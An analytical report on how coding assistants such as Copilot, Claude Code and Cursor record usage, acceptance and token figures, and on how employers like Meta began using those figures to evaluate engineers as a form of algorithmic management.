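# Coding Assistant Telemetry as an Instrument of Algorithmic Management

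## The data coding assistants collect and the case for judging engineers by them

Coding assistants are AI tools that suggest, write or edit code for software engineers. Among the best known are Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. These tools automatically send records of their use, called telemetry, to their makers and to administrators at the customer. The records show who used the tool, how many of its suggestions they accepted and how much text, counted in tokens, the model processed. Companies wanted these records to run the software, but in 2025 and 2026 some employers also began to judge engineers by them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, made AI use an official criterion for appraising its staff, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). In September 2026 the company told engineers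 that it would not evaluate them by adoption dashboards or token counts. Meta presents this change as a clarification, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, calls it a U-turn.

### Working with a coding assistant

The oldest way to use an assistant is the inline suggestion, or autocomplete for code. As the engineer types, the tool proposes the next few words or lines, which the engineer can accept with a keystroke. In chat, the engineer asks questions in ordinary language, such as why a test fails. An agent takes on a whole task, plans the steps, edits files, runs commands, reads the errors and tries again. GitHub says its agents can work without direct supervision, though they typically need a person's approval before sensitive steps such as running a command or merging finished code.

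Agents have changed what a session looks like. *SWE-chat*, a dataset of 6,000 real sessions by open-source developers, contains more than 63,000 prompts from people and 355,000 tool calls, which are single actions by the agent such as opening a file. That is about ten prompts per session and between five and six agent actions per prompt, so most of the activity logged in such a session is the agent's. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don’t Vibe, They Control* (2025) still directed the work. They liked agents as collaborators but did not hand work over to them completely.

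Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their makers measure and charge for use by the token. An agent usually sends the model its instructions, the relevant files and the session history at every step, so an hour of agent work can use far more tokens than a question in chat.

### Why the tool reports to the employer

The most obvious reason to track each engineer's use is cost. Until June 1, 2026, a quick chat question and an agent session of several hours could cost a Copilot customer the same amount. GitHub (2026) then began charging by tokens. A business seat still costs $19 a month and an enterprise seat $39, but each now comes with credits of the same value, which token use draws down. Inline suggestions use no credits, and administrators can set budgets for individual users. When Anthropic added a usage dashboard in 2025, some customers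 wanted to be sure they did not "blow out their spend", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic adds usage tracking to Claude Code as enterprise AI spending surges*. Companies can also use per-person figures to catch accidents. Shopify, the e-commerce company, cuts off an engineer's access when spending jumps within a day, and has found agents running out of control that way, Gergely reports in *The Pulse*.

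Licences are another reason to track individual use, because an employer pays for each seat whether or not anyone uses it. GitHub publishes a script that sends a reminder to anyone who has not used Copilot for 30 days, warning that the company will withdraw their seat after 30 more. To run it, the employer needs the date each named person last used the tool.

Security staff also want these records, since an agent can run commands and change code. GitHub's audit log, which keeps entries for 180 days, includes agent activity on GitHub's website and names the person who started each agent. It leaves out prompts that engineers type on their own machines, but large customers can now get those too. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a live feed of prompts, responses and tool calls that these customers can send to their security systems. Because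 billing, licence management and security all need records with a name attached, an employer can later use the same records to judge the person named.

### One working day and its records

Take an engineer whose employer pays for Copilot in the editor and Claude Code in the terminal, the window for typed commands, and has switched on reporting for both. (Neither starts that way. When GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics dashboard and API in public preview* (2025) appeared, the metrics were off by default, and a company must configure Claude Code's detailed export itself.)

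When an engineer signs in and starts typing, Copilot's licence report records the time of the latest sign-in, the time of the latest use and the feature used. Each inline suggestion adds to a count of suggestions shown and, if the engineer accepts it, to counts of acceptances and lines added. A question in the editor's chat panel adds to a count of requests.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code logs the time and length of each prompt an engineer sends, along with an identifier that links the prompt to everything the agent then does. The text of the prompt is hidden by default. An administrator can reveal it with one setting, which also reveals the model's replies unless a separate setting keeps them hidden. For each request to the model, Claude Code records the model's name, the tokens read and written, an estimated cost and the duration. For each tool the agent runs, it records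 the tool's name, its running time and whether it succeeded. For each edit the agent proposes, it records the programming language and whether the edit was accepted. It also measures active time, separating the engineer's typing and reading from the agent's own work.

Before lunch the engineer has Claude Code save the fix as a commit, which is a labelled set of changes, and open a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared code. Two more counters go up. The engineer spends the afternoon in a design meeting and explaining an unfamiliar part of the system to a new colleague, and neither tool records either activity.

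The reports summarize an engineer's day in a few rows. Anthropic's *Claude Code Analytics API*, which lets a company's own software fetch the figures, returns daily totals. Anthropic's sample row identifies one user by email address and lists eight commits, 342 lines of code added and 128 removed. Copilot's per-user report lists the engineer's login and the credits used. Cursor's *Admin API* returns similar data, including an email address, a date, the lines added and the number of AI-suggested lines accepted.

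Access differs from tool to tool. The table draws on the documentation of GitHub, Anthropic and Cursor's *Usage Analytics*.

| Tool | What the figures show about one person | Who can see them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Requests, acceptances, lines of code, credits used | Enterprise administrators and billing managers; others to whom the company gives a viewing role | GitHub |
| Claude Code | Place in a top-ten list by pull requests or lines; in the version billed by use, monthly spending and accepted lines | Administrators and owners; in the version billed by use, developer and billing roles as well | Anthropic |
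| Cursor | Messages sent, suggestions accepted, agent-written lines accepted, side-by-side comparison with colleagues | Administrators see everyone; the whole team sees a leaderboard of the top users | Cursor |

The engineer's own manager is on these lists only if the manager holds one of the roles, but administrators of all three tools can download the figures and pass them on. Some companies have also built their own displays. Gergely reports that a web page at the software company Salesforce shows any colleague's token spending.

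### How large firms evaluate engineers

Large firms usually review engineers once or twice a year. The engineer writes an account of the period's work, a few colleagues add comments, and the manager drafts a rating on a short scale that might run from "below expectations" to "greatly exceeds". The manager works from a rubric that sets out what the firm expects at each job level. Pay rises, bonuses and promotions depend heavily on the rating, so a firm can reward AI use by changing the rubric. Jake Paul, an analyst quoted by SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, would bet that within a year a meaningful share of large firms will make "demonstrates AI fluency" a rated skill, based on some measure of usage volume.

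The manager's draft then goes to calibration, a meeting in which managers of neighbouring teams compare their drafts and settle the ratings together, so that a lenient manager's team doesn't collect more top marks than a strict one's. They have to compare engineers whose work has little in common, often without knowing all of them, and a figure that exists for every engineer is easy to bring into the discussion. Ratings also matter in layoffs, because a firm that has to choose among hundreds of people in a few weeks will look for facts it holds about all of them in the same form, and past ratings are among the few it has.

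Algorithmic management is the use of data and software to direct, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. Coding-assistant telemetry becomes part of it when an employer uses the records to rate, rank or select engineers.

### The employer's argument

Employers seldom write out their reasoning in full, but the reasons that executives, vendors and commentators give combine into an argument with five premises. Counting the figures towards a rating, a promotion or a dismissal requires all five, while taking back an idle licence requires little more than a correct date of last use.

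1. The data are accurate. The tools write each record as the event happens, so nobody has to remember or estimate anything. A network fault or an engineer's settings can stop the editor from reporting, and GitHub therefore adds signals from its own servers to find active users whom the editor's reports miss. Anthropic lets a company fix centrally where Claude Code sends its records, so that a developer cannot redirect them. When Anthropic works out how much finished code came from Claude Code, it counts only lines and pull requests where it has high confidence, and it describes the result as an underestimate. Token counts also feed the invoice, which gives buyer and seller a financial reason to get them right.

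2. The data reflect output or skill. If assistants help engineers work faster, then engineers who use them more should, other things equal, get more done. GitHub has built this idea into Copilot's impact dashboard, which divides the average number of pull requests merged by engaged users by the average for users it classes as passive. In GitHub's worked example the engaged group merges 20 a month and the passive group 10, for a multiplier of two. There is some evidence on skill as well. Anthropic found that sessions ended in success more often the more expertise a person had in the subject, though the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. At Shopify, the head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that the engineers whose tokens cost the most turned out to be doing in-depth work. The chief executive of Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, told Fortune (2026)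 that pushing token use was "directionally correct", although he thought some firms had got carried away and would sooner rank engineers by output.

3. The data remain informative when rewards depend on them. The employer's reason for attaching rewards at all is that many workers will not otherwise try the tool. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave roughly 5,000 office, sales and research staff an internal AI assistant. In the first month 14.8% of them used it. The company then required 200 queries a month and fined repeat offenders, and another 31.2% used it for the first time in April and 9.1% in May. Software engineers can be reluctant too: about 30% of the developers surveyed by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, trust AI output little or not at all, according to DORA's *Finding balance in the era of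 tokenmaxxing*. On this reasoning a target carries people past the cost of learning, and the figures then show who has really taken the tool up. The premise can survive some gaming, meaning use that raises the figure without doing more of the work, as long as there is little of it or managers can spot it. They have some means to do so, because the logs can show what the tokens went on, and Thawar talks to Shopify's top spenders about what they are building.

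4. The data treat workers alike. Here the employer's best point concerns the alternative. Managers remember last month better than last winter, know the people who sit near them better than those who work from home, and may favour engineers who resemble them. A counter applies one definition to everybody and has no information about an engineer's accent or age. In calibration it gives a lenient manager and a strict one the same figure to start from, and it can help a quiet engineer whom nobody in the room would have spoken up for. Scale counts as well. Even LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers that is critical of token counts, grants that they are objective and automated and work across thousands of engineers.

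5. The use of the data is lawful. The employer pays for the tool, controls the accounts, usually owns the code and already holds the records for billing and security. Employers have wide freedom to decide what they reward, and in most of the United States they may dismiss a worker for any reason that the law does not forbid. Makers have also limited what the standard reports reveal. A company can restrict who sees Claude Code's dashboard, and Anthropic told VentureBeat that the dashboard contained nothing about what people were actually doing, only how much they used the tool and how often they accepted its work. Where the law asks for more, such as notice to staff or the consent of a works council, an employer can argue that it need only follow the procedure.

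## How usage, acceptance and token figures are calculated

The employer's first premise is that the data are accurate. Their accuracy depends on what each figure counts, and GitHub, Anthropic and Cursor count different things under similar names.

### Active users and requests

The simplest figure is the number of active users. GitHub's *Reconciling Copilot usage metrics across dashboards, APIs, and reports* defines a person as active on any day they interacted with Copilot in their code editor. GitHub also counts active users over the previous 7 and 28 days. Cursor counts anyone who used at least one AI feature during the period. By any of these definitions, an engineer who asks one question counts the same as one who runs agents all day.

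GitHub sorts Copilot users into phases according to the features they used on at least two of the past 28 days. People who take inline suggestions or let an agent edit files in the editor are "code first". People who use Copilot's command-line tool, cloud agent or code reviewer are "agent first", or "multi-agent" if they use two or more of these. Most of the rest are "passive users", a misleading name, because it covers engineers who ask Copilot questions every day and type the code by hand. The baseline for the multiplier on GitHub's impact dashboard, which includes passive users, can therefore contain people who rely on Copilot daily. An engineer who has never written a prompt can become "agent first" if the company has Copilot review every pull request automatically, because GitHub counts those reviews as use by the person who opened the pull request.

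Request counts are also hard to compare. GitHub's main count for Copilot includes only prompts that a person deliberately sent, not actions such as opening the chat panel. Its request count for the command-line tool also includes the follow-up calls that the agent makes on its own. One instruction can therefore add one to the first count and dozens to the second.

### Acceptance rate

An acceptance rate is the number of suggestions a person accepts divided by the number the tool offers. For Copilot, GitHub calculates it from two counters:

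acceptance rate = code acceptance count ÷ code generation count

The generation counter goes up by one for each block of code that Copilot produces, so a chat answer with four blocks adds four. According to GitHub, the acceptance counter goes up by one each time the engineer uses a built-in command such as "apply to file", "insert at cursor" or the Copy button. Selecting the code and pressing Ctrl+C adds nothing. If two engineers get the same four-block answer and each copies only the second block, the one who clicks Copy has an acceptance rate of 25% and the one who presses Ctrl+C has a rate of 0%. GitHub equates this ratio with the "code completion acceptance rate" on its dashboard, although the counters for each person also include chat. To get a person's rate for inline suggestions alone, an employer has to use the breakdown by feature.

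For each of Claude Code's file-editing tools, Anthropic divides accepted edits by accepted plus rejected edits, so 45 acceptances and 5 rejections give a rate of 90%. Copilot's denominator also includes inline suggestions that engineers ignore. For that reason alone, Claude Code's rate will usually be much higher.

Cursor counts autocomplete and larger edits separately, and customers have mixed up the counts. In August 2025 a customer, Dawny33 (2025), reported on Cursor's forum that most of the company's developers seemed to have accepted more lines than Cursor had suggested. One developer's record for a single day listed 1,349 accepted lines out of a total of zero. A Cursor staff member explained that the total comes from the developer's commits, while accepted lines include lines the developer may have later changed or deleted, and called them "two different counts that are not comparable".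 The staff member recommended comparing accepted with rejected edits. In the same record the developer had accepted five edits, rejected none, and taken 31 of 107 autocomplete suggestions. An administrator would therefore get an acceptance rate of 29% from autocomplete suggestions and 100% from edits, and could not calculate one from lines because the total was zero.

A sample leaderboard in Cursor's *Analytics API* documentation also shows more lines accepted than suggested. One developer has 61,709 agent-written lines accepted and 51,092 suggested, a ratio of 1.21.

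### Why agents break the acceptance rate

An acceptance rate makes sense when the tool offers small suggestions that the engineer accepts or rejects. Copilot's agent edits files directly, and GitHub leaves those edits out of its suggestion figures, though it includes the lines in the total of lines added. The engineer judges the work afterwards by reading the changes or running the tests, and may discard half of it without doing anything that counts as a rejection. As an engineer hands more work to the agent, the rate is based on fewer inline suggestions, and it can't be calculated once there are none.

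Claude Code asks before it edits a file, at least at first. The engineer can approve a single edit or choose not to be asked again, and a company can also approve edits in advance. Anthropic's detailed export records the source of each decision as "user_temporary" for a one-time yes and "config" for an edit approved automatically by a setting or an earlier permission. An engineer who approves the first edit of a session and lets the agent make another 99 without asking has 100 acceptances after looking at only one edit. A rejection can be just as uninformative, because Anthropic also records a "reject" when the engineer dismisses a permission prompt without answering. The daily totals from Anthropic's analytics service give only the numbers accepted and rejected, so a manager who has only those totals can't tell how many edits a person considered.

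### Three developers

Developer A sees 400 inline suggestions in a month and accepts 120. Developer B sees 50 and accepts 30. Developer C works only through an agent in the editor.

| | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| B | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| C | 0 | 0 | none |
| A and B pooled | 450 | 150 | 33% |
| Mean of A's and B's rates | | | 45% |

Either of the last two rows could appear on a slide as "the team's acceptance rate". The pooled rate weights each developer by their share of the suggestions. A's share is eight ninths, so the pooled rate is 8/9 × 30% + 1/9 × 60%, or 33%. The mean weights A and B equally. If A goes on holiday, the pooled rate rises to 60% although nobody has changed how they work.

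C has no acceptance rate, which is different from a rate of zero. If a spreadsheet fills the blank with a zero, the mean for the three developers becomes 30% and C ranks last, though C may use AI more than the other two combined. The ranking also depends on the metric. B has the highest acceptance rate, A has the most acceptances, and C would probably have the most lines added.

B's 60% also rests on few observations. If each suggestion were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval would be about 46% to 74% for B and about 25% to 35% for A. The gap between the two rates is too wide to be chance over a month, but a gap of that size could easily be chance over a day. If an engineer sees only five suggestions that day, accepting one more raises the rate by 20 points.

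### What a high or a low rate can mean

B accepts twice as large a share of suggestions as A, possibly because B is more skilled with the tool and writes names and comments clear enough for the model to predict the next line correctly. But B may also be working on easier code, asking for suggestions only at good moments, or accepting them without reading them.

A classroom study supports the last possibility. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a first-year programming course an autocomplete tool and an hour to solve a problem. The researchers secretly made the tool suggest an occasional wrong line, such as one that counted down where the student needed to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the Tab key also accepted a larger share of the wrong lines (rank correlation 0.73). Some of this is arithmetic, since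 a student who accepts nearly everything will accept nearly all the wrong lines too. First-year students are also not professional engineers. Even so, if acceptance rates rose with skill alone, this pattern would not appear. Students with high rates also did no better on the problem (correlation −0.10).

In the same experiment, the acceptance rate depended heavily on how acceptance was defined. Hutchison and colleagues counted a suggestion as accepted only if the student didn't immediately change or delete it. On average, a student accepted about 18 suggestions by this definition, took another 18 but immediately edited or deleted them, and ignored 36, for an acceptance rate of about 25%. If every press of the Tab key counts as an acceptance, the rate is about 48%.

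The timing of suggestions can also change the acceptance rate. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that used typing speed, pauses and other editor activity to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion, and held back those unlikely to be accepted. Nine developers at one research centre used it regularly. The filter removed about 35% of suggestion requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Removing only suggestions that nobody would have accepted could have raised the rate to 28% at most (18.4 ÷ 0.65), so something else must have changed between the periods with and without the filter, perhaps the tasks. An engineer who turns off automatic suggestions and requests them with a key does roughly the same filtering by hand.

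The tool's maker can also change everyone's acceptance rate at once. GitHub first tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to its article *The road to better completions*. It now also tunes for how many accepted characters stay in the code. The model announced in that article had a 12% higher acceptance rate than the previous one, so an engineer's rate could rise without any change in how they work.

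A low acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from a careful reviewer, an unusual codebase that the model handles badly, or a fast typist who never looks at the suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) therefore uses a separate cancel rate, which counts only suggestions that the developer dismissed, for instance with the escape key, and not those the developer typed past. Copilot's acceptance rate does not distinguish between the two.

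To separate these explanations, an analyst needs to know about the code and the developer as well as whether the suggestion was accepted. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) combined 66,329 logged decisions with data on the surrounding code, the developer's characteristics and the project environment. The makers' daily totals contain little of this context. GitHub treats a high acceptance rate as a sign that Copilot's suggestions are relevant and useful, so the rate mainly measures the product.

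### Lines of code and AI's share of them

GitHub reports both "lines suggested", which Copilot proposed in completions and chat, and "lines added", which reached the editor. According to GitHub, lines added include the agent's edits but lines suggested do not, so an engineer can add far more Copilot lines than Copilot suggested. Dividing one count by the other therefore doesn't give a meaningful percentage.

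Claude Code's "lines accepted" figure excludes rejected suggestions but does not subtract lines that the engineer deletes after accepting them. Customers who connect their GitHub account also get an estimate of how much merged code came from Claude Code. When someone merges a pull request, Anthropic's software takes the added lines, ignores trivial ones such as a lone bracket, and looks for matches in Claude Code sessions that edited the same files. It checks sessions from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it. Code that the engineer has rewritten by more than 20% does not count.

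The two figures can differ widely for the same piece of work, even though each is correct by its own definition. If an engineer accepts 200 lines from Claude Code on Monday, deletes 80 of them on Tuesday, rewrites 60 heavily and merges the result on Wednesday, lines accepted stay at 200 but the merged-code figure is at most 60. If the engineer had waited four weeks to merge, the merged-code figure would be zero. A pull request counts as made "with Claude Code" if a single line in it came from the tool.

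Cursor calculates the share of AI-written code commit by commit. It stores a signature, a kind of fingerprint, of every line its AI suggests, and compares these with the lines in the same author's later commits. Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* then works out the human share by subtraction:

non-AI lines = max(0, total lines − AI lines)

In the documentation's example, a commit adds 120 lines, of which 50 came from autocomplete and 40 from the agent. That leaves 30 lines for the person and makes the AI share 75%. The human count includes every line that Cursor cannot recognise, such as code the engineer pasted from another company's chatbot. Cursor warns that an automatic formatter can invalidate the signatures by rearranging the code, so the human count can include Cursor's own AI lines too. Because of the "max" in the formula, the human count becomes zero if the AI lines ever outnumber the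 total, which hides the contradiction. An engineer who amends a commit, for example to correct its description, may also appear to have made it twice.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* defines the share more simply, as the characters inserted by completion divided by all characters written. This avoids matching lines after the fact, but it covers only code written in the editor and does not reflect what happens to that code later.

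### Tokens and credits

Because an agent resends the session at every step, tools use a cache, a temporary store that lets the model reread already processed text at a lower cost. Anthropic therefore reports four kinds of token: input, output, tokens written to the cache and tokens read from it. The input figure includes only input tokens that were neither written to the cache nor read from it.

Token totals depend heavily on which types of token an employer counts. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) measured an agent workload in which cache reads, which are repeated input, made up 94.75% of all tokens, while output, the new text from the model, made up 0.36%. A report that added up only input and output would show about 3,800 of every million tokens. Cache reads also dominated one company's Claude Code records, where 99.3% of 15.31 billion prompt tokens came from the cache. This cut the cost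 by 88.6% compared with paying the normal input price for everything (*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026)).

Token totals also depend on habits that have little to do with the amount of work. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, the agent re-read about 70,000 tokens per turn in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth. An engineer who keeps one session open all week will therefore use more tokens than a colleague who sends the same prompts but starts a new session for each task. Totals also vary by chance. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agents ran on the same problems several times, and the most expensive runs generally used twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Using fewer tokens doesn't always lower the bill, either. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test in which removing 38.4% of the tokens from tools' output raised the bill by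 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover what it had lost.

GitHub reports tokens per person only for the Copilot command-line tool and the Copilot app. Since June 2026 it has also reported each person's total AI credits, without splitting them by feature or model. GitHub's *AI credits consumed per user now in the Copilot usage metrics API* (2026) describes this total as a signal for analysing consumption and refers customers to their billing data for invoices. Inline suggestions use no credits, so an engineer who accepts hundreds of them a week but uses no other Copilot feature will have a total of zero.

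### From company totals to named people

In October 2024, GitHub (2024) released a Copilot reporting service that grouped figures by enterprise, organization (a unit within an enterprise) and team, not by individual user. On October 28, 2025, GitHub opened a preview in which the dashboard still showed company totals, but administrators could download a record for each user. Organization-level reports start from December 12, 2025. The service left preview on February 27, 2026, and GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) presents the individual records as a way to find out where teams need training or better documentation. A week later, GitHub (2026) added each user's command-line sessions, requests and tokens.

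By July 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code dashboard already listed team members by email address, with each person's average daily spending and accepted lines. The Cursor record that Dawny33 posted in August 2025 also had a field for the developer's email address.

| | Copilot | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate per person | Accept actions ÷ code blocks generated | Accepted edits ÷ (accepted + rejected) | Autocomplete: accepted ÷ suggested. Agent: lines accepted ÷ lines suggested |
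| Lines per person | Suggested, added, deleted | Accepted | Suggested and accepted, plus AI lines in each commit |
| AI share of finished code | Not reported; a dashboard shows the agent's share of changed lines | Estimated from merged pull requests | Estimated from commits |
| Pull requests per person | Not in the individual report | Yes, with GitHub connected | For cloud agents |
| Team figures | The customer builds them from individual records | Labels the customer adds to the detailed export | The whole team, or people the administrator selects |
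| Individual reports | Preview October 2025, general release February 2026 | By July 2025 | By August 2025 |

GitHub leaves teams with fewer than five licensed users out of the file that links people to teams, but those users still have individual records.

The definitions can also change during a review period. On April 10, 2026, GitHub began including command-line activity in Copilot's main totals, among them prompts, lines added and the two counters used to calculate the acceptance rate. GitHub's *Copilot CLI activity now included in usage metrics totals and feature breakdowns* (2026) warned customers that the totals "have changed meaning" and that they should check any thresholds based on them. An engineer who works mostly in the terminal may have missed a company's target in March and met it in May without working any differently. The acceptance rate now also depends on where an engineer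 starts an agent, because the counters include activity from the command-line tool but not from the editor's agent. One of GitHub's reference pages still describes command-line use as absent from the breakdown by feature, but also lists it as one of the features.

### What the records leave out

Most of Copilot's detailed figures come from the engineer's editor. If the engineer has switched telemetry off, GitHub can tell from its server signals only that they were active, not what they did. GitHub's reports then show an active user with no lines of code and no breakdown by feature, who can look much like someone who opened Copilot once and gave up. Old software has similar effects, because GitHub requires minimum versions of the editor and the Copilot extension, and Cursor collects analytics only from version 1.5 onwards.

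The figures leave out some of the places where engineers use AI. GitHub does not count Copilot Chat on its website or in its mobile app, so an engineer who often asks it design questions in the browser but writes the code alone may have no recorded use. Anthropic's analytics reports exclude Claude Code use through cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which many large companies use to reach Claude. Its estimate of merged code also excludes companies that have Anthropic retain no data, and code that companies host on their own GitHub servers.

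Usage records can carry the wrong name, be incomplete or count the same person more than once. An engineer who signs in to Claude Code with an API key, a password-like code for software, appears under the name of the key, which several people may share. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the user fields to identify who made a request when a team calls Claude from a shared Slack channel. Even when a company has fixed where the detailed export is sent, a developer can switch off parts of it unless the company has also locked those settings. A Copilot user who belongs to three organizations within a company is counted in the totals of all three.

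Late data cause smaller errors. GitHub's figures for a given day can take up to three days to be complete, so a file that a manager downloads on the last day of a review period will undercount the final days, especially for the people who were busiest then.

### How far the first premise holds

Each of these counters works roughly as its maker describes. If Copilot's report lists 120 acceptances, someone almost certainly pressed an accept button about 120 times, so the employer's argument is right on that point. The employer's other argument, that the figures must be correct because they feed the invoice, applies only to the invoice itself. GitHub tells customers not to use its per-person credit count for billing, and Anthropic calls the spending figures in its dashboard estimates.

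Usage records give an employer an unreliable account of how much a person uses AI. Anthropic defends its merged-code figure as a deliberate underestimate, and that caution is sensible when a company is deciding whether the tool is worth its price. But the figures can distort a ranking of engineers because the software doesn't miss the same share of everyone's work. It misses more for engineers who rewrite the agent's code thoroughly than for those who merge it untouched, more for those who work in the browser than for those who work in the editor, and more for those who copy with the keyboard than for those who click. Before comparing two engineers, an employer would have to check that they use the same tool in the same places, with the same version and settings, over a period in which the maker did not change the definitions. Even then, the comparison would cover only how much they used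 the tool, not whether usage figures predict what an engineer produces.

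## When recording AI use becomes algorithmic management

Employers can use the same records to check invoices and to judge engineers, but only some of these uses amount to managing people. The employer's remaining premises matter only for those uses, since a token count can explain a bill without being valid or fair.

### Six mechanisms of control

The concept of algorithmic management goes back to a 2015 study of ride-hailing drivers by Lee and colleagues, according to *Algorithmic Management*, an article on its history. In *Algorithms at Work* (2020), Kellogg, Valentine and Christin reviewed the literature that followed. They built on Richard Edwards, who in 1979 described the workplace as "contested terrain", where managers introduce technology to get more value from labour and workers resist. In this tradition, managers direct, evaluate and discipline workers. Kellogg and colleagues found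 that employers use algorithms for each of these tasks in two ways, for six mechanisms in total. The table gives an example of each from coding assistants.

| Managers' task | Mechanism | What the employer does with software | Example with usage data | Workers' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Restricting | Limits what workers can see or do | Cutting off access when an engineer's spending reaches a cap | Disempowerment |
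| Direct | Recommending | Steers workers towards the choice it prefers | Reminding an engineer who has not opened Copilot for 30 days | Manipulation |
| Evaluate | Recording | Collects detailed data on work | Storing each engineer's daily prompts, lines and tokens | Surveillance |
| Evaluate | Rating | Turns data into a score or rank | Ranking engineers by tokens or accepted lines | Discrimination |
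| Discipline | Replacing | Removes workers who score badly | Counting low AI use against someone in a layoff | Precarity |
| Discipline | Rewarding | Gives high scorers more pay or better work | Paying a larger bonus for heavy AI use | Stress |

The last column comes from accounts of workers' experience, so it suggests what may go wrong but not how often. Kellogg and colleagues also describe workers' resistance, which they call "algoactivism". Engineers who give an agent pointless work to raise their token count are doing something similar.

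In a ride-hailing app, one company's software can handle all six mechanisms. It offers the trip, logs the route, averages passengers' ratings and blocks drivers whose average falls too low. Software firms usually separate these steps. The coding assistant records usage, a dashboard may rank engineers, and months later a manager and a calibration committee settle each engineer's rating. This separation lets an employer truthfully say that the tool evaluates nobody, and it leaves engineers little chance of finding out whether the committee discussed their usage figures.

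Kellogg and colleagues treat recording as a form of evaluation. Taken literally, that makes every company that pays by the token an algorithmic manager, because it has to know who spent what. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) uses a narrower definition, covering software that fully or partly automates tasks that human managers used to do. It lists 15 such uses, grouped into instruction, monitoring and evaluation. The four evaluation uses are setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and maintaining a performance leaderboard. Under this definition, keeping a billing record is not evaluation unless somebody uses the record for one of these purposes.

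In practice, recording AI use becomes algorithmic management when a named engineer's usage figure can affect their pay, rating, assignments or job security. Engineers who wrongly believe the figure counts will behave much as if it did, so an employer can get many of the effects of algorithmic management, good and bad, without adopting it as a policy.

### Four uses of the same record

Employers use coding-assistant records for product analytics, cost control, adoption coaching and individual evaluation. Each needs a different amount of detail about individuals.

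| Use | Typical question | Detail needed | What can happen to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product analytics | Does the new model give better suggestions? | Totals by feature or team | Nothing |
| Cost control | Why did the bill double? | Spending by account, above all for outliers | A cap, or a question about a runaway agent |
| Adoption coaching | Who would benefit from training? | Individual records | An offer of help |
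| Individual evaluation | Who deserves the higher rating? | Individual figures that are comparable between people | A change in pay, promotion or employment |

Product analytics rarely requires identifying individual engineers. A company that wants to know whether a new model suits its code can compare the pooled acceptance rate before and after the switch. Cost control requires identifying engineers only when their spending is unusual, as in Shopify's check for sudden jumps.

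Coaching is the hardest use to separate from evaluation because both rely on the same individual records to answer nearly the same question. A trainer who sees that somebody never uses the agent still has to find out why. An engineering leader quoted by LeadDev describes resistance that token dashboards "detect but can't diagnose". Some engineers do not want a job that consists of directing agents. The leader calls this "an identity concern, not a capability one", and a training course won't settle it. If the trainer is also the manager who drafts the engineer's rating, the engineer has good reason to take the offer of help as a warning.

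Evaluation requires the most accurate data, because an error that hardly matters in a trend line can change who gets a bonus. Meta moved between several of these uses in less than a year.

### Meta's criterion and its withdrawal

On paper, Meta's policy initially focused on results. HR Grapevine (2025), citing Business Insider, reported that Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, told staff in a memo on November 13, 2025, that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" from 2026. Meta would leave usage figures out of the 2025 reviews but reward people whose use of AI had made an exceptional difference to their own work or their team's. An engineer could satisfy that wording with one well-chosen tool that saved colleagues weeks and used hardly any tokens.

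In January 2026 Meta introduced Checkpoint, a review platform that groups employees into four categories, according to Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune that the aim was a simpler process with "greater emphasis on rewarding outstanding performance". Heise's *Meta ties employee performance to AI usage*, citing the news outlet The Information, reports that Checkpoint could analyse how many lines a developer had written with AI, along with some 200 other data points such as errors in the code and the amount written without AI. Employees with the highest ratings could expect bonuses of up to 200%. A Meta personnel manager described the platform as a way to capture effectiveness and not as an activity tracker. With so many inputs, the number of AI-written lines could have weighed heavily in a rating or hardly at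 all. Even so, Meta was now using one system to record AI use and to rate and reward employees. The Information contrasted companies that nudged their staff towards AI, such as Microsoft, with others that were "forcing the issue", and placed Meta in the second group.

One employee then added a public ranking. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes "Claudeonomics", a page that tracked token use across a workforce of more than 85,000, listed the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Total use over 30 days passed 60 trillion tokens, and the top user averaged 281 billion. Munis estimates that this user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens, the price without caching. If caching cut Meta's cost by the same share as it did for the company in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding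 Agents*, the figure would be nearer $160,000.

Claudeonomics went offline in April, two days after The Information wrote about it. Its closing notice described it as a fun way to look at tokens and gave the sharing of its data outside the company as the reason for the closure. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken the page down and that "Meta did not request this action". Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers, according to The Information, so closing the unofficial page did not end the tracking.

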